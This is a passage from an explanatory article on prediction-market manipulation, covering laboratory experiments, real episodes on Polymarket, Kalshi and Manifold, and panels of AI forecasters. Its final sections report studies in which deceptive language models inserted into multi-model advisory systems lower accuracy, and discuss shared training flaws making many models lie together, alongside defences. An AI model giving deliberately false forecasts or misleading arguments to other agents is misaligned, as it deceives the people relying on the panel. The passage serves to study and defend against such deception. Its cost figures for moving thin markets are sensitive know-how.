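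Veiga and Vorsatz used a robot as the manipulator in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (2008), a working paper that they published in 2010. They ran 36 sessions with 12 students each, 432 in all. The asset was worth 125, 375 or 525 units. In half the sessions, a robot bought ten of the 48 shares early in each round and sold them later. The students knew that an uninformed robot was trading, but not what it would do.

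The robot raised the average price significantly in only one of nine situations, when the asset was worth 125 and four of the students knew this for certain. In that situation, the average price was 303 with the robot and 234 without it. Uninformed students apparently mistook the robot's early buying for insiders' purchases. By the end of the round, the price was 237 with the robot and 213 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

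The robot didn't lose money by influencing the market, however. It earned between 1,391 and 1,502 units per round, while a student could guarantee an average of 1,367 by not trading. Manipulators can profit by buying early and selling to those who follow. Traders also found it harder to correct the price because they couldn't sell shares they didn't own.

### A manipulator with a third of the money

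Deck and colleagues gave their manipulators much bigger advantages. Eight traders bought and sold an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private hint that was right two thirds of the time. If six of the eight hints favored 100, the price should have been 94. Forecasters who couldn't trade watched the market and divided their own money between the two outcomes.

In 16 of the 20 rounds of the main session, there was also a manipulator who knew the true value and had four times as much cash as an ordinary trader, or a third of the total. Her pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong outcome, not on her trading profits or losses.

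The correlation between the average price and the price that all eight hints would justify was 0.69 without manipulators, 0.59 in a separate session where the traders had extra cash, and 0.02 in the session with manipulators. Forecasters with experience of earlier markets did no better than chance, and novices did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

The manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but made only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. Offers not yet accepted therefore still contained useful information, and the most successful forecasters relied on them instead of on prices. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, similarly found that forecasters did better when they saw every offer and trade than when they saw only a summary of prices. Trading volume was also a clue to manipulation,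 averaging about 26 trades in rounds with a manipulator and 16 in rounds without one.

Deck and colleagues found that the manipulators would have made money in almost 70% of their rounds. Knowing the outcome probably helped, since it let them pick out bad offers. The experiment shows that manipulation can make a price useless as a forecast, but with only one session of each kind, it doesn't show how often this would happen.

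### Prices that people no longer trusted

A manipulator can also do damage by making people distrust an accurate price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, each with eight traders and four managers. The traders had a separate contract for each of three possible states of the world. After watching the trades, the managers voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. They earned 400 units if they adopted the policy that suited the true state, lost 400 if they adopted another, and earned 100 from the status quo. Following the market therefore paid more than the status quo, on average, if the market was right more than 62.5% of the time.

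In about half of the rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In seven sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were present. In the other seven, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

| | Highest price was on the true state | Managers' votes that followed the highest price |
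|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% |
| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 58% |

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. Managers could have earned an average of 374 units by always following the market, but their votes were worth only 237, or 37% less. When manipulators were present, following the market would still have beaten the status quo. The managers did worse than the status quo, partly because many voted for a policy that ranked lower in the market.

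They could have used the gap between the two highest prices to decide when to trust the market. In 28 markets with manipulators, the highest price was at least four times the second highest, and in 25 of those it was on the true state. Choo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) in which some participants had reasons to mislead the rest. Markets did better than group discussions, but people trusted the discussions more.

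### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Manipulators | What they were paid for | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and others (2006) | Some of the traders | Trading profits and a high price | No loss of accuracy |
| Oprea and others (2007) | Some of the traders | Trading profits and misleading observers | No loss of accuracy |
| Veiga and Vorsatz | A robot with no information | Nothing (it followed a program) | A temporary rise in one situation of nine |
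| Deck and colleagues | One trader with a third of the cash | Misleading forecasters | Prices became uninformative |
| Choo and colleagues | Two of eight traders | Trading profits and a wrong policy | True state ranked first in about 70% of markets, down from over 90% |

The size of the manipulators' stake outside the market explains part of the pattern. In Choo's experiment, a trader's starting cash and contracts were worth 250 units, so a bonus of 1,000 outweighed any trading loss. Deck's manipulators did not have to worry about trading losses.

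It also matters whether other people can tell which way the manipulator is pushing. In the 2006 experiment, everyone knew that manipulators wanted a high price. In the experiments by Deck and Choo, the direction changed from round to round but was always away from the truth. Such trades aren't the harmless noise that Hanson and Oprea's theory assumes.

Finally, some trader has to know that the price is wrong. For one of Deck's traders, a single hint justified a price of only 67 or 33, so she couldn't be confident that a price of 55 was wrong. In Choo's experiment, when the true state was Y and the manipulators bought contracts on X, only two of the six ordinary traders knew that X was false. The other four knew only that Z was false and couldn't tell from high prices for X and Y which was being manipulated. Telling everyone that manipulators were present helped only a little.

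*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) points out that laboratory traders are typically undergraduates who receive stylized information about abstract topics. Traders in real markets may be better informed.

### Large traders and followers

Smart and colleagues used simulations to study "whales", traders with far more money than anyone else. In each simulation, 100 well-informed bettors repeatedly received noisy information about an election, while a whale always valued the contract 0.1 too high. The whale needed about 40% of all the money to cause a meaningful error.

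Their price formula explains why. If the other bettors are right on average, the error in the price is

(whale's share of the money) × (error in the whale's valuation).

With 40% of the money and a valuation that is 0.1 too high, the whale raises the price by 0.04. But if the right price is 0.50, a manipulator who trades as if the event were certain can raise the price by 0.05 with only 10% of the money. Keeping every trader below 40% therefore doesn't protect the market from deliberate manipulation.

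The error grows if other bettors treat the price itself as evidence, which Smart and colleagues call herding. Suppose they give the price a weight of h and their own information a weight of 1 − h. For a whale with a share ρ of the money, the formula above then becomes

error = ρ × (error in the whale's valuation) / (1 − h(1 − ρ)).

If a trader with 30% of the money is wrong, the market price is off by 30% of that trader's error when nobody herds, 46% when the strength of herding, h, is 0.5, and the full error when h is 1. In the simulations, moderate herding barely slowed the market's recovery from a shock, but complete herding made the price oscillate and recover more slowly.

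The simulations have a fixed number of bettors, so they leave out the newcomers who improve accuracy in Hanson and Oprea's model. If well-informed newcomers doubled the total money in the market, a whale's share would fall from 40% to 20% and its effect on the price would halve. Newcomers who assume the price is right wouldn't help, because they would see no reason to trade against it.

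## What has happened when people tried to move real prediction markets?

People have accused each other of rigging election odds for more than a century. In 1916, Charles Evans Hughes led Woodrow Wilson in the New York betting market, and newspapers printed Democrats' claims that the market was rigged, according to Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*. Economists who studied attempts to move election odds mostly concluded that the attempts failed quickly. A large experiment has since found that small distortions can last at least two months. Traders have also found ways to profit that don't depend on misleading anyone about the odds.

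### Racetracks, Iowa, Berlin and Intrade

In a study published in 1998, Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses at racetracks, where the odds depend on how much money people have put on each horse. He cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect on the odds was gone within about 20. Because he withdrew the money himself, the result mainly shows that other bettors hadn't followed him.

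Rhode and Strumpf studied US election betting in the early twentieth century, when politicians often bet on themselves to make their campaigns look stronger. They also placed 15 bets of their own in the Iowa Electronic Markets' two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election. They concluded that attempts to move prices had only brief effects. Other researchers examined an attempt to manipulate markets during Berlin's 1999 state election. Rothschild and Sethi (2016) studied an apparent attempt during the 2012 US presidential race, when a trader placed a large order for Mitt Romney contracts on the exchange Intrade.

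It is hard to say how long the distortions in Berlin and on Intrade lasted because, as *How manipulable are prediction markets?* points out, nobody knows what the prices would have been without the manipulation. If a price jumps after a large order and falls an hour later, other traders may have been correcting the distortion or reacting to news.

In 2003, the US government cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on geopolitical events, before anyone could trade, partly because critics feared manipulation. The market would not have let anyone bet on where or when an attack would happen, but critics worried that terrorists would place bets to distract attention from their real targets. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned of "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm".

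### Pushing 817 markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi supplied the missing comparison by choosing at random which prices to move. They used Manifold, a site where people bet on each other's questions with a currency called mana. Users couldn't exchange mana for cash, but they could donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar.

Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 yes/no markets into three groups. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed a single bet in each market in two of the groups, raising the price by 5 percentage points in one group and lowering it by 5 points in the other. They left the third group alone. The table shows the average price gap between the raised and lowered groups, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

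| Time since the bet | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 |

Other traders undid a quarter of the push in the first week but less than half of it in two months. Prices moved back faster in some markets than in others:

| Type of market | Gap after a week | Gap in the remaining markets |
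|---|---|---|
| More trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| More traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| More comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| More trading in total | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted. A Metaculus forecast gives traders a reason to think a Manifold price is wrong. Without an outside estimate, they may take the price as evidence.

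In their simulations, 11 traders who had widely differing opinions and ignored the price eventually reversed about 40% of a 5-point push, and 61 such traders reversed 82%. When the 11 traders gave the market price 80% of the weight in forming their opinions, they reversed only 16%, and when they believed the price completely, they reversed none of it.

In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether money would make traders more alert. From December 2024 to February 2025, they moved prices up or down by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for US dollars. The gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days. It shrank faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed 43% of the push when betting redeemable currency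 and 51% when betting mana, so redeemable currency made no clear difference.

### Why the earlier results looked better

Part of the explanation is statistical. The standard errors in the main experiment imply that an ordinary Manifold price moved by about 5 points in a week and 11 in a month for unrelated reasons, so a 5-point push in a single market soon becomes impossible to detect. Rhode and Strumpf's 15 bets could reveal a quick rebound, but they couldn't rule out a small lasting effect.

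The reward for correcting a price also differed. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. If the right price was 50%, a trader who reversed a 5-point move could expect to gain about ten cents. In the follow-up, the average bet was $15.72, and a trader who reversed it could expect to gain around 60 cents. Few people would study a question for either amount. Camerer's bettors, by contrast, were about to see a race, and they had seen enough similar races to roughly agree on the odds.

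Smart and colleagues object that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from exchanges that strictly limited how much each person could bet. On PredictIt, the limit was $3,500 per market as of 2025. Such a limit keeps out a manipulator with millions to spend, so we can infer little from these exchanges' good record about exchanges without limits.

The Manifold results have limits. The markets had only 27 traders on average when the bets took place, and traders might have immediately corrected a push of 40 points, rather than the 5 points used, which left prices looking plausible. But a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts, so Rasooly and Rozzi think they somewhat understated the danger. They also suspect that a push of the same size would last longer in a market with much more money, because it would cost more to undo and would look more like information,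 but they haven't tested this.

Small pushes reduce average accuracy only slightly. Moving a price by 5 points in a random direction adds 0.0025 to its expected Brier score, and the part of the move that remains after a week adds 0.0014. Small pushes matter more when a decision depends on a threshold. If a governor will order an evacuation at 30% and the market price is 32%, a typical push would lower the price to 27%, and it would still be about 28% a week later.

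### The man who bet on Trump

In October 2024, a group of fairly new accounts on the cryptocurrency-based exchange Polymarket began buying contracts on Donald Trump. According to the LessWrong post *Isn't this just someone rich, spending money*, they had deposited about $35 million and spent $33 million, always on Trump or other Republicans. Trump's price rose, and many people suspected someone was trying to make him look like the favorite.

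Polymarket investigated and concluded that one person was behind the accounts. The company said the trader was acting on "personal views of the election" and that it had found no sign of manipulation, according to a statement quoted in The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets*. Fortune (2024) reports that the trader was French and, by Polymarket's account, had extensive trading experience.

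On the public evidence, this was probably a very large honest bet. A manipulator, as defined earlier, accepts expected losses to move a price, but someone who sincerely thinks Trump is underpriced expects a profit, however much his buying moves the price. The use of several accounts doesn't settle the question, since a trader who wants to buy cheaply also has reason to hide the size of his orders. Trump's victory doesn't settle it either, because he could have won whether the right price was 50% or 65%.

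The trader's motive made little difference to anyone reading the price as a forecast, though. One person's opinion strongly influenced a number that news outlets presented as the view of a crowd. The market was also easier to move than people might have expected from its fame. At the time of the LessWrong post, about 35,000 Trump contracts were on sale at the best available price of 60.7 cents, so a trader could have bought them all for a little over $21,000.

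On October 25, a different user bought $3 million of Trump contracts at once. There were so few sellers that the price briefly hit 99 cents, DL News reports. Anyone who sold at that price had an excellent chance of a large profit, which explains why the spike was short. An experienced trader who wanted a good price would have bought more slowly, but carelessness explains the order as well as manipulation does.

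Trading volume is an unreliable guide to how easily someone can move a price. Fortune describes evidence of wash trading on Polymarket. Wash traders buy from themselves or from accomplices to make a market look busier, which adds to the volume without adding anyone who might correct a false price.

### What $100 can do

Most election markets are far smaller than the one on the presidency. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's US congressional races, using data up to August 10. People had bet $133 million on three exchanges, mostly on a few famous races. On Polymarket, 87% of the markets had total volume below $10,000. In 69% of those small markets that had current offers to buy or sell, $100 was enough to move the price by at least 5 cents.

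A manipulator who spends $100 raising a price steadily from 50 to 55 cents gets about 190 contracts. If the right price was 50 cents, they are worth $95, so her expected loss is only about $5. Another trader can expect to gain roughly the same amount by correcting the price, which is a poor return for researching an obscure House race. The study measured only the immediate change in price, but the Manifold experiment suggests that a 5-cent push in a quiet market could last for weeks.

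The same study found that 68% of the betting on these races came from 1% of Polymarket's accounts, and 17% came from ten accounts. One person can have several accounts, so the betting may be even more concentrated than that.

News outlets can report the price change caused by a larger bet before other traders correct it. In an article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews (2026) describes a trader who bet over $44,000 that Matt Mahan would win the California governor's race. The price rose to 96% while Mahan was polling at about 4%. Other traders gradually brought it down, but by then the New York Post and the California Post had reported a surge of support for Mahan. The same article describes a CNN segment based on a market with $16,000 in total volume, and says a few hundred dollars might move the price in a market that size by 10 points.

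Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, cites a case from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary. A trader bet more than $1 million on the reality television star Spencer Pratt, which moved the odds for only nine seconds, according to Kalshi's own analysis. Kalshi has an obvious interest in this result, but it is plausible for a busy market, where other traders can make a large profit by correcting an error caused by a million-dollar order.

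Even so, when Pratt finished third, some supporters cited his high pre-vote odds as evidence of fraud, according to Bangkokbiznews. Shortly before the November midterms, The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reported experts' fears that voters would again trust the odds too much and blame fraud when the results differed.

### A fake poll

People can try to move a market's price without trading. In August 2026, an unknown company called Median Strategies published invented polls of three races. One showed Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her opponent, and Bass's campaign shared it.

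*What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that Bass's price on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts on Bass six minutes after the post. The typical trade in that market that week was under $10. The fake polls of Wisconsin and Nevada had no visible effect on either exchange.

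The 21-year-old who made the fake polls called them a social experiment and denied placing any bets, although the episode looked like a scheme to buy contracts, raise their price with false news and sell them. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi found no trades by him on these races and that he doesn't appear to have had a Polymarket account.

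Kalshi argues that the small reaction shows its markets filter out misinformation, because traders lose money if they act on false reports. Two cents is a small change for a poll with a 12-point lead, but the price of 63 cents already favored Bass, and careful readers had good reason to doubt an unknown pollster. A forged poll under a respected pollster's name would be a harder test. Falsified evidence can also mislead honest traders who would have resisted a manipulator's bets.

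### Bets by people who already know

The most common scandals of 2026 involved bets made with inside knowledge. Unlike a manipulator, who moves the price away from what she believes, an insider moves it toward the truth. This improves the forecast, even though the insider may be breaking the law, taking money from people who couldn't have known, or revealing a military secret.

A special forces soldier bet on the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, and Trump's teleprompter operator profited from knowing what Trump was about to say. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) analyzed all of Polymarket's settled markets and found that long-shot bets on military events won 52% of the time. Long shots should usually lose, so some of these bettors probably knew in advance what would happen.

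The improvement in the forecast can be too small to be useful. OPB's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) describes someone who bet about $64,000 that President Biden would pardon four particular people in the last hours of the presidency. The odds of those pardons were falling to almost zero at the time, but all four people received them. The trader made $316,346 from these bets and an earlier one on a pardon for Biden's son. If the trader had inside knowledge, other people looking at the price learned almost nothing from it.

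Exchanges look for both insiders and manipulators. Polymarket has a team of 16 and a surveillance system that sends hundreds of alerts a day, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). One warning sign is a burst of trades from several new accounts on the same device. By late October 2026, the company had investigated dozens of bets on the midterms, and a person familiar with the cases told NPR that it had referred at least two to the CFTC, the federal regulator. A large bet from a new account can come from an insider, a manipulator or a confident amateur, so investigators need to learn who placed it.

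### Changing the answer

A trader can also make a false forecast come true, or make the exchange pay out as if it had. In September 2024, Polymarket offered a side bet that paid according to the price in its main presidential market on a certain date, rather than the election result. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports accusations that wealthy traders placed large orders in the main market to win a $4 million pot in the smaller one. They failed, according to Naked Capitalism's *A Failed Attempt at Market Manipulation* (2024), which argues that exchanges should not offer such contracts. A trader who would lose money by moving the main price may still profit overall if her side bet is large enough.

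The same method appears to have worked on a much larger scale with Bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Dai, Jia and Yu of Stanford and Singapore Management University, studies a contract that Polymarket launched on February 12, 2026. It paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A trader could buy the contract and then buy Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level.

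After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each period. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even, which is when a small price change is most likely to decide the result. In those periods, about a quarter of the price change reversed within ten seconds of the close, as one would expect if the buyers had no information about Bitcoin's value.

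Dai and colleagues then looked at the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading. When one side had at least a 90% chance just before the end and the late trading went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. They identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, about one in 300 of those that traded the contract. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

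Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Heavy buying in the last ten seconds will often change the result whatever the buyers' motives, and the paper selected the 821 accounts because they had profited in the suspicious periods. The best evidence of manipulation comes from a change in the rules. In August 2026, Polymarket stopped using the price at a single instant and began using an average, soon set to cover the final 60 seconds. Under the 60-second rule, a trader who waits until the last ten seconds has to raise Bitcoin's price by $60 to raise the average by $10.

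The last-second pattern largely disappeared after the change. In the 79 days before it, the same method identified 921 accounts, which had made $7.4 million in suspicious periods. In the next 79 days, those accounts made $8,000. Polymarket's longer, fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract was also safer, even though it used the original rule, without averaging. Late trading in that contract rose by only about 7% and had no detectable effect on the price.

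Other traders may have tampered with the source that an exchange uses to decide who won. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* describes a Polymarket contract on when Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. Just before the contract paid out, a staff member allegedly changed the war map used to decide it, despite strong evidence that Russia hadn't taken the city. French authorities are also investigating whether someone interfered with weather sensors to make a $119 bet pay $21,398.

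In these cases, a well-informed trader might correctly forecast the official result and still mislead anyone who wanted to know about the war or the weather. Adding honest traders wouldn't help, because their bets can't correct a false map. The exchange has to choose a source that is hard to falsify, or combine several sources, as a forecasting panel combines its members' forecasts.

False odds might change the outcome of an election. The economist Rajiv Sethi told NPR that a candidate who seems to be losing momentum may do worse as a result. Donors and volunteers may give up, for example. Breen, in *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*, quotes Zitzewitz as saying that the risk is probably greatest early in a primary, when several candidates are competing to become a faction's main choice. Zitzewitz sees less evidence that odds sway voters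 once only two candidates remain. In 2024, a US appeals court found too little concrete evidence of the danger to block Kalshi's election contracts, but said that proof of campaigns encouraging supporters to buy contracts could change its view.

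## Do these rules protect a panel of AI forecasters or advisers?

An organizer can now fill a forecasting panel with AI models instead of people. A language model answers within minutes, can forecast the same event ten times, and has no business interest in the outcome. Means and medians work the same way whoever supplies the numbers, so two liars in ten distort a median no more if they are AI models than if they are people. But if one AI model lies, others on the panel may too, because whatever makes it give false forecasts can also affect its copies, its successors and other companies' models trained in similar ways.

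### Ten runs of one forecaster

By late 2025, the best AI forecasters had caught up with human experts. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) used ForecastBench, a public set of questions for comparing AI forecasters with people, to test a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On about 500 questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 0.145 for the general public. The difference between the system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance.

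On harder questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A combination of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. The models in these tests are at least a year old, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

The system runs ten agents that each search the news separately and give a probability. The table compares the mean and median of their forecasts with those of the human panels on the same questions.

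| Panel | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| General public, about 49 people per question | 0.1586 | 0.1450 |
| Superforecasters, about eight per question | 0.1123 | 0.1110 |
| Ten AI runs | 0.1140 | 0.1138 |

A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest forecasts scored 0.1142 on the AI runs. The median helped the public most, probably because some people answered carelessly. It made almost no difference to the AI runs, but none of them was lying, so the near-tie doesn't mean the three rules are equally safe.

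The scores also imply that the runs agreed closely. A single run scored 0.1182, and the mean of ten improved on that by 0.0042. Under squared error, this improvement equals the variance of the ten forecasts, so their typical standard deviation was only about 6.5 percentage points. If eight honest runs had that spread around 0.75, two liars at 0.01 would lower the mean by 15 points but the median by only about 2. Using the median is therefore an easy precaution against a few corrupted runs.

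Extremizing made a bigger difference than the choice of average. Multiplying the log-odds of the mean by √3, as Neyman and Roughgarden's theory suggests for large panels, improved the mean's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge too much, often giving 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.85. Averaging can't remove this caution, or any other fault that all ten runs share.

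### Which models to combine

Using different models does not guarantee a good combined forecast, even though their mistakes should vary more than those of repeated runs of one model. Douven asked 15 models, without internet access, about 94 events that were decided after the models' training data ended. The mean of their forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

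Douven then used 160 earlier questions to learn a weight for each model. The best weighted combination scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' than to models that were accurate on their own. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

Much of this improvement may come from avoiding extreme probabilities. Douven also found a formula that uses only the difference between two models' forecasts and cannot return a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73. It scored 0.243, nearly as good as the full combination. Negative weights also give liars a new way to manipulate the result. A model that knows its weight is negative can lower the combined forecast by reporting too high a probability, which looks like support for the event.

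Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker models can replace a stronger one. They used ForecastBench data to form 16 groups of models and tried every pair that excluded the group's best model. In 11 groups, at least one pair with learned weights matched or beat the best model, but they identified these pairs after seeing the results. A randomly chosen pair would have matched the best model 28% of the time with learned weights and 6% with a plain mean.

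Larger panels did not help much. The number of successful groups rose from 11 with two models to 12 with three, then returned to 11 with four or five. Peng and colleagues also cite a finding by Aitchison and others that the strongest models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a somewhat weaker but different model may add more than another strong one.

### Counting independent votes

Correlated errors make a panel worth less than its size suggests. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their mean is

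σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The mean of m independent forecasters has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For example, ten models with a correlation of ρ = 0.4 are equivalent to 10/4.6, or about 2.2, independent models. A hundred are equivalent to about 2.46, and the figure never exceeds 1/ρ, or 2.5, however many models are added.

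*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports similar figures for a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

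Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they looked. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such case. Better weighting of the models closed at most 11% of the gap between their actual voting and voting with independent errors, even when the weighting method had access to the correct answers.

The task was not forecasting, and the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But Kohli also found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on three other tasks, so the result doesn't depend on one set of sentences.

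Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in a much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

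Two models can also be nearly identical without the organizer knowing. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An organizer who used both would count nearly the same opinion twice, as in a Sybil attack, even though nobody intended one.

### When one flaw produces a majority

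The effective number of votes describes ordinary mistakes, so an organizer can't use it to predict how many models will start lying together. That depends on what the models have in common.

Suppose a panel has nine models. Five come from developer A, two from B, and one each from C and D. A flaw in A's training makes all five of its models forecast 0.01 on questions about A's products. B's models give 0.70 and 0.75, C's gives 0.80, and D's gives 0.85.

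| Rule | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.350 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.296 |
| Median | 0.010 |
| Median within each developer, then across developers | 0.763 |

The median of nine forecasts tolerates four liars, but this one flaw produces five. If each model independently had a 5% chance of lying, a majority would lie on about one question in 30,000. If each developer had that 5% chance instead, and its models all lied together, a majority would lie on one question in 20.

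In the last row of the table, each developer gets one vote. Serious damage then requires two developers to be flawed at once, which happens about 1.4% of the time if their flaws are independent. But A's five models count as one even when all of them are honest and good. The organizer also has to know which models are related, and she may not, as the pair from Google and Writer shows.

Against ordinary mistakes, using several developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a claim with probability

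p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each model's error rate, p, is 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering p to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. Using more accurate models can therefore reduce shared errors more than using more varied ones.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These were honest errors, however, and a deliberate bias found only in one developer's models would be a stronger reason to buy from several developers.

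The same researchers describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The organizer gives a model a claim and, separately, its opposite. If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one. A forecasting panel could similarly check that a model's probabilities for "the bridge will open on time" and "the bridge will not open on time" add up to 1. This catches contradictory answers, but a model can still pass if its lies are consistent with each other.

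### Letting a model read the arguments

A median can't distinguish a panel member who has read an inspection report from one who runs the ferry, because it uses only their numbers. A model that reads everyone's reasoning might be able to. Alur and colleagues tried several versions of such a supervisor on the ten runs:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
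| Supervisor reads the reasoning and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean, no supervisor | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor also searches for facts that would settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

Reading alone made the forecast worse than a plain mean, and the supervisors tended to give too much weight to outliers, which is dangerous when an outlier may come from a liar. The supervisor beat the mean only when it could look things up, such as how often similar events had happened. Even then, the system used the supervisor's forecast only if the supervisor was highly confident in the change, and otherwise kept the mean. The gain of 0.0015 was less than a quarter of the gain from extremizing.

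None of those runs involved lying either. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) added deceptive models to a "mixture of agents", a system in which models read and build on each other's answers. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a seventh reads the second set and gives the final answer.

In one test, the system answered multiple-choice questions about a long passage. The final model couldn't see the passage and had to rely on the other models' arguments. The honest models had been told the right answers. In the worst case Wolf and colleagues found, each of the other models had only part of the passage, and one deceptive model in the second group lowered accuracy from 93% to 44%. The final model scored 38% with no help.

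The damage was smaller when every adviser had the full passage. With a different final model, one liar that argued against the right answer lowered accuracy from 97% to 88%, and one that only argued for a wrong answer lowered it to 96%. Three liars did the most harm at the start of the chain. Accuracy was 23% when the first three models lied and 64% when the next three did, partly because these later liars had read honest answers and wrote less convincing lies.

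On a test of general questions, one deceptive model cut the seven-model system's win rate against a reference model from 49% to 38%. The final model achieved about the same rate by itself, so the deception cancelled the benefit of using several models.

If one of seven forecasters lies, that forecaster can move the average probability by at most about 14 percentage points. A liar who submits an argument has no such limit, because a reader who finds it convincing may ignore everyone else. The reader can also make the same mistakes as the liar. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades others, it overrates those less accurate than itself, especially if they come from the same company, because it marks shared errors as correct.

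An AI forecaster also may not have reached its forecast through the argument it gives. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that AI agents can write coherent reasoning that doesn't support their conclusions. This is especially hard to detect in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet.

### Defences against a deceptive adviser

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences against their worst case on the reading test:

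| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Tell the final model which advisers' answers resemble each other | 55% |
| Answer repeatedly with different advisers left out, then take a majority vote | 61% |
| Answer repeatedly with different advisers left out, discard the smaller group of similar answers, then answer from the rest | 80% |
| Sort the advisers' answers into two groups by similarity and discard the smaller group | 82% |
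| No liar present | 92% |

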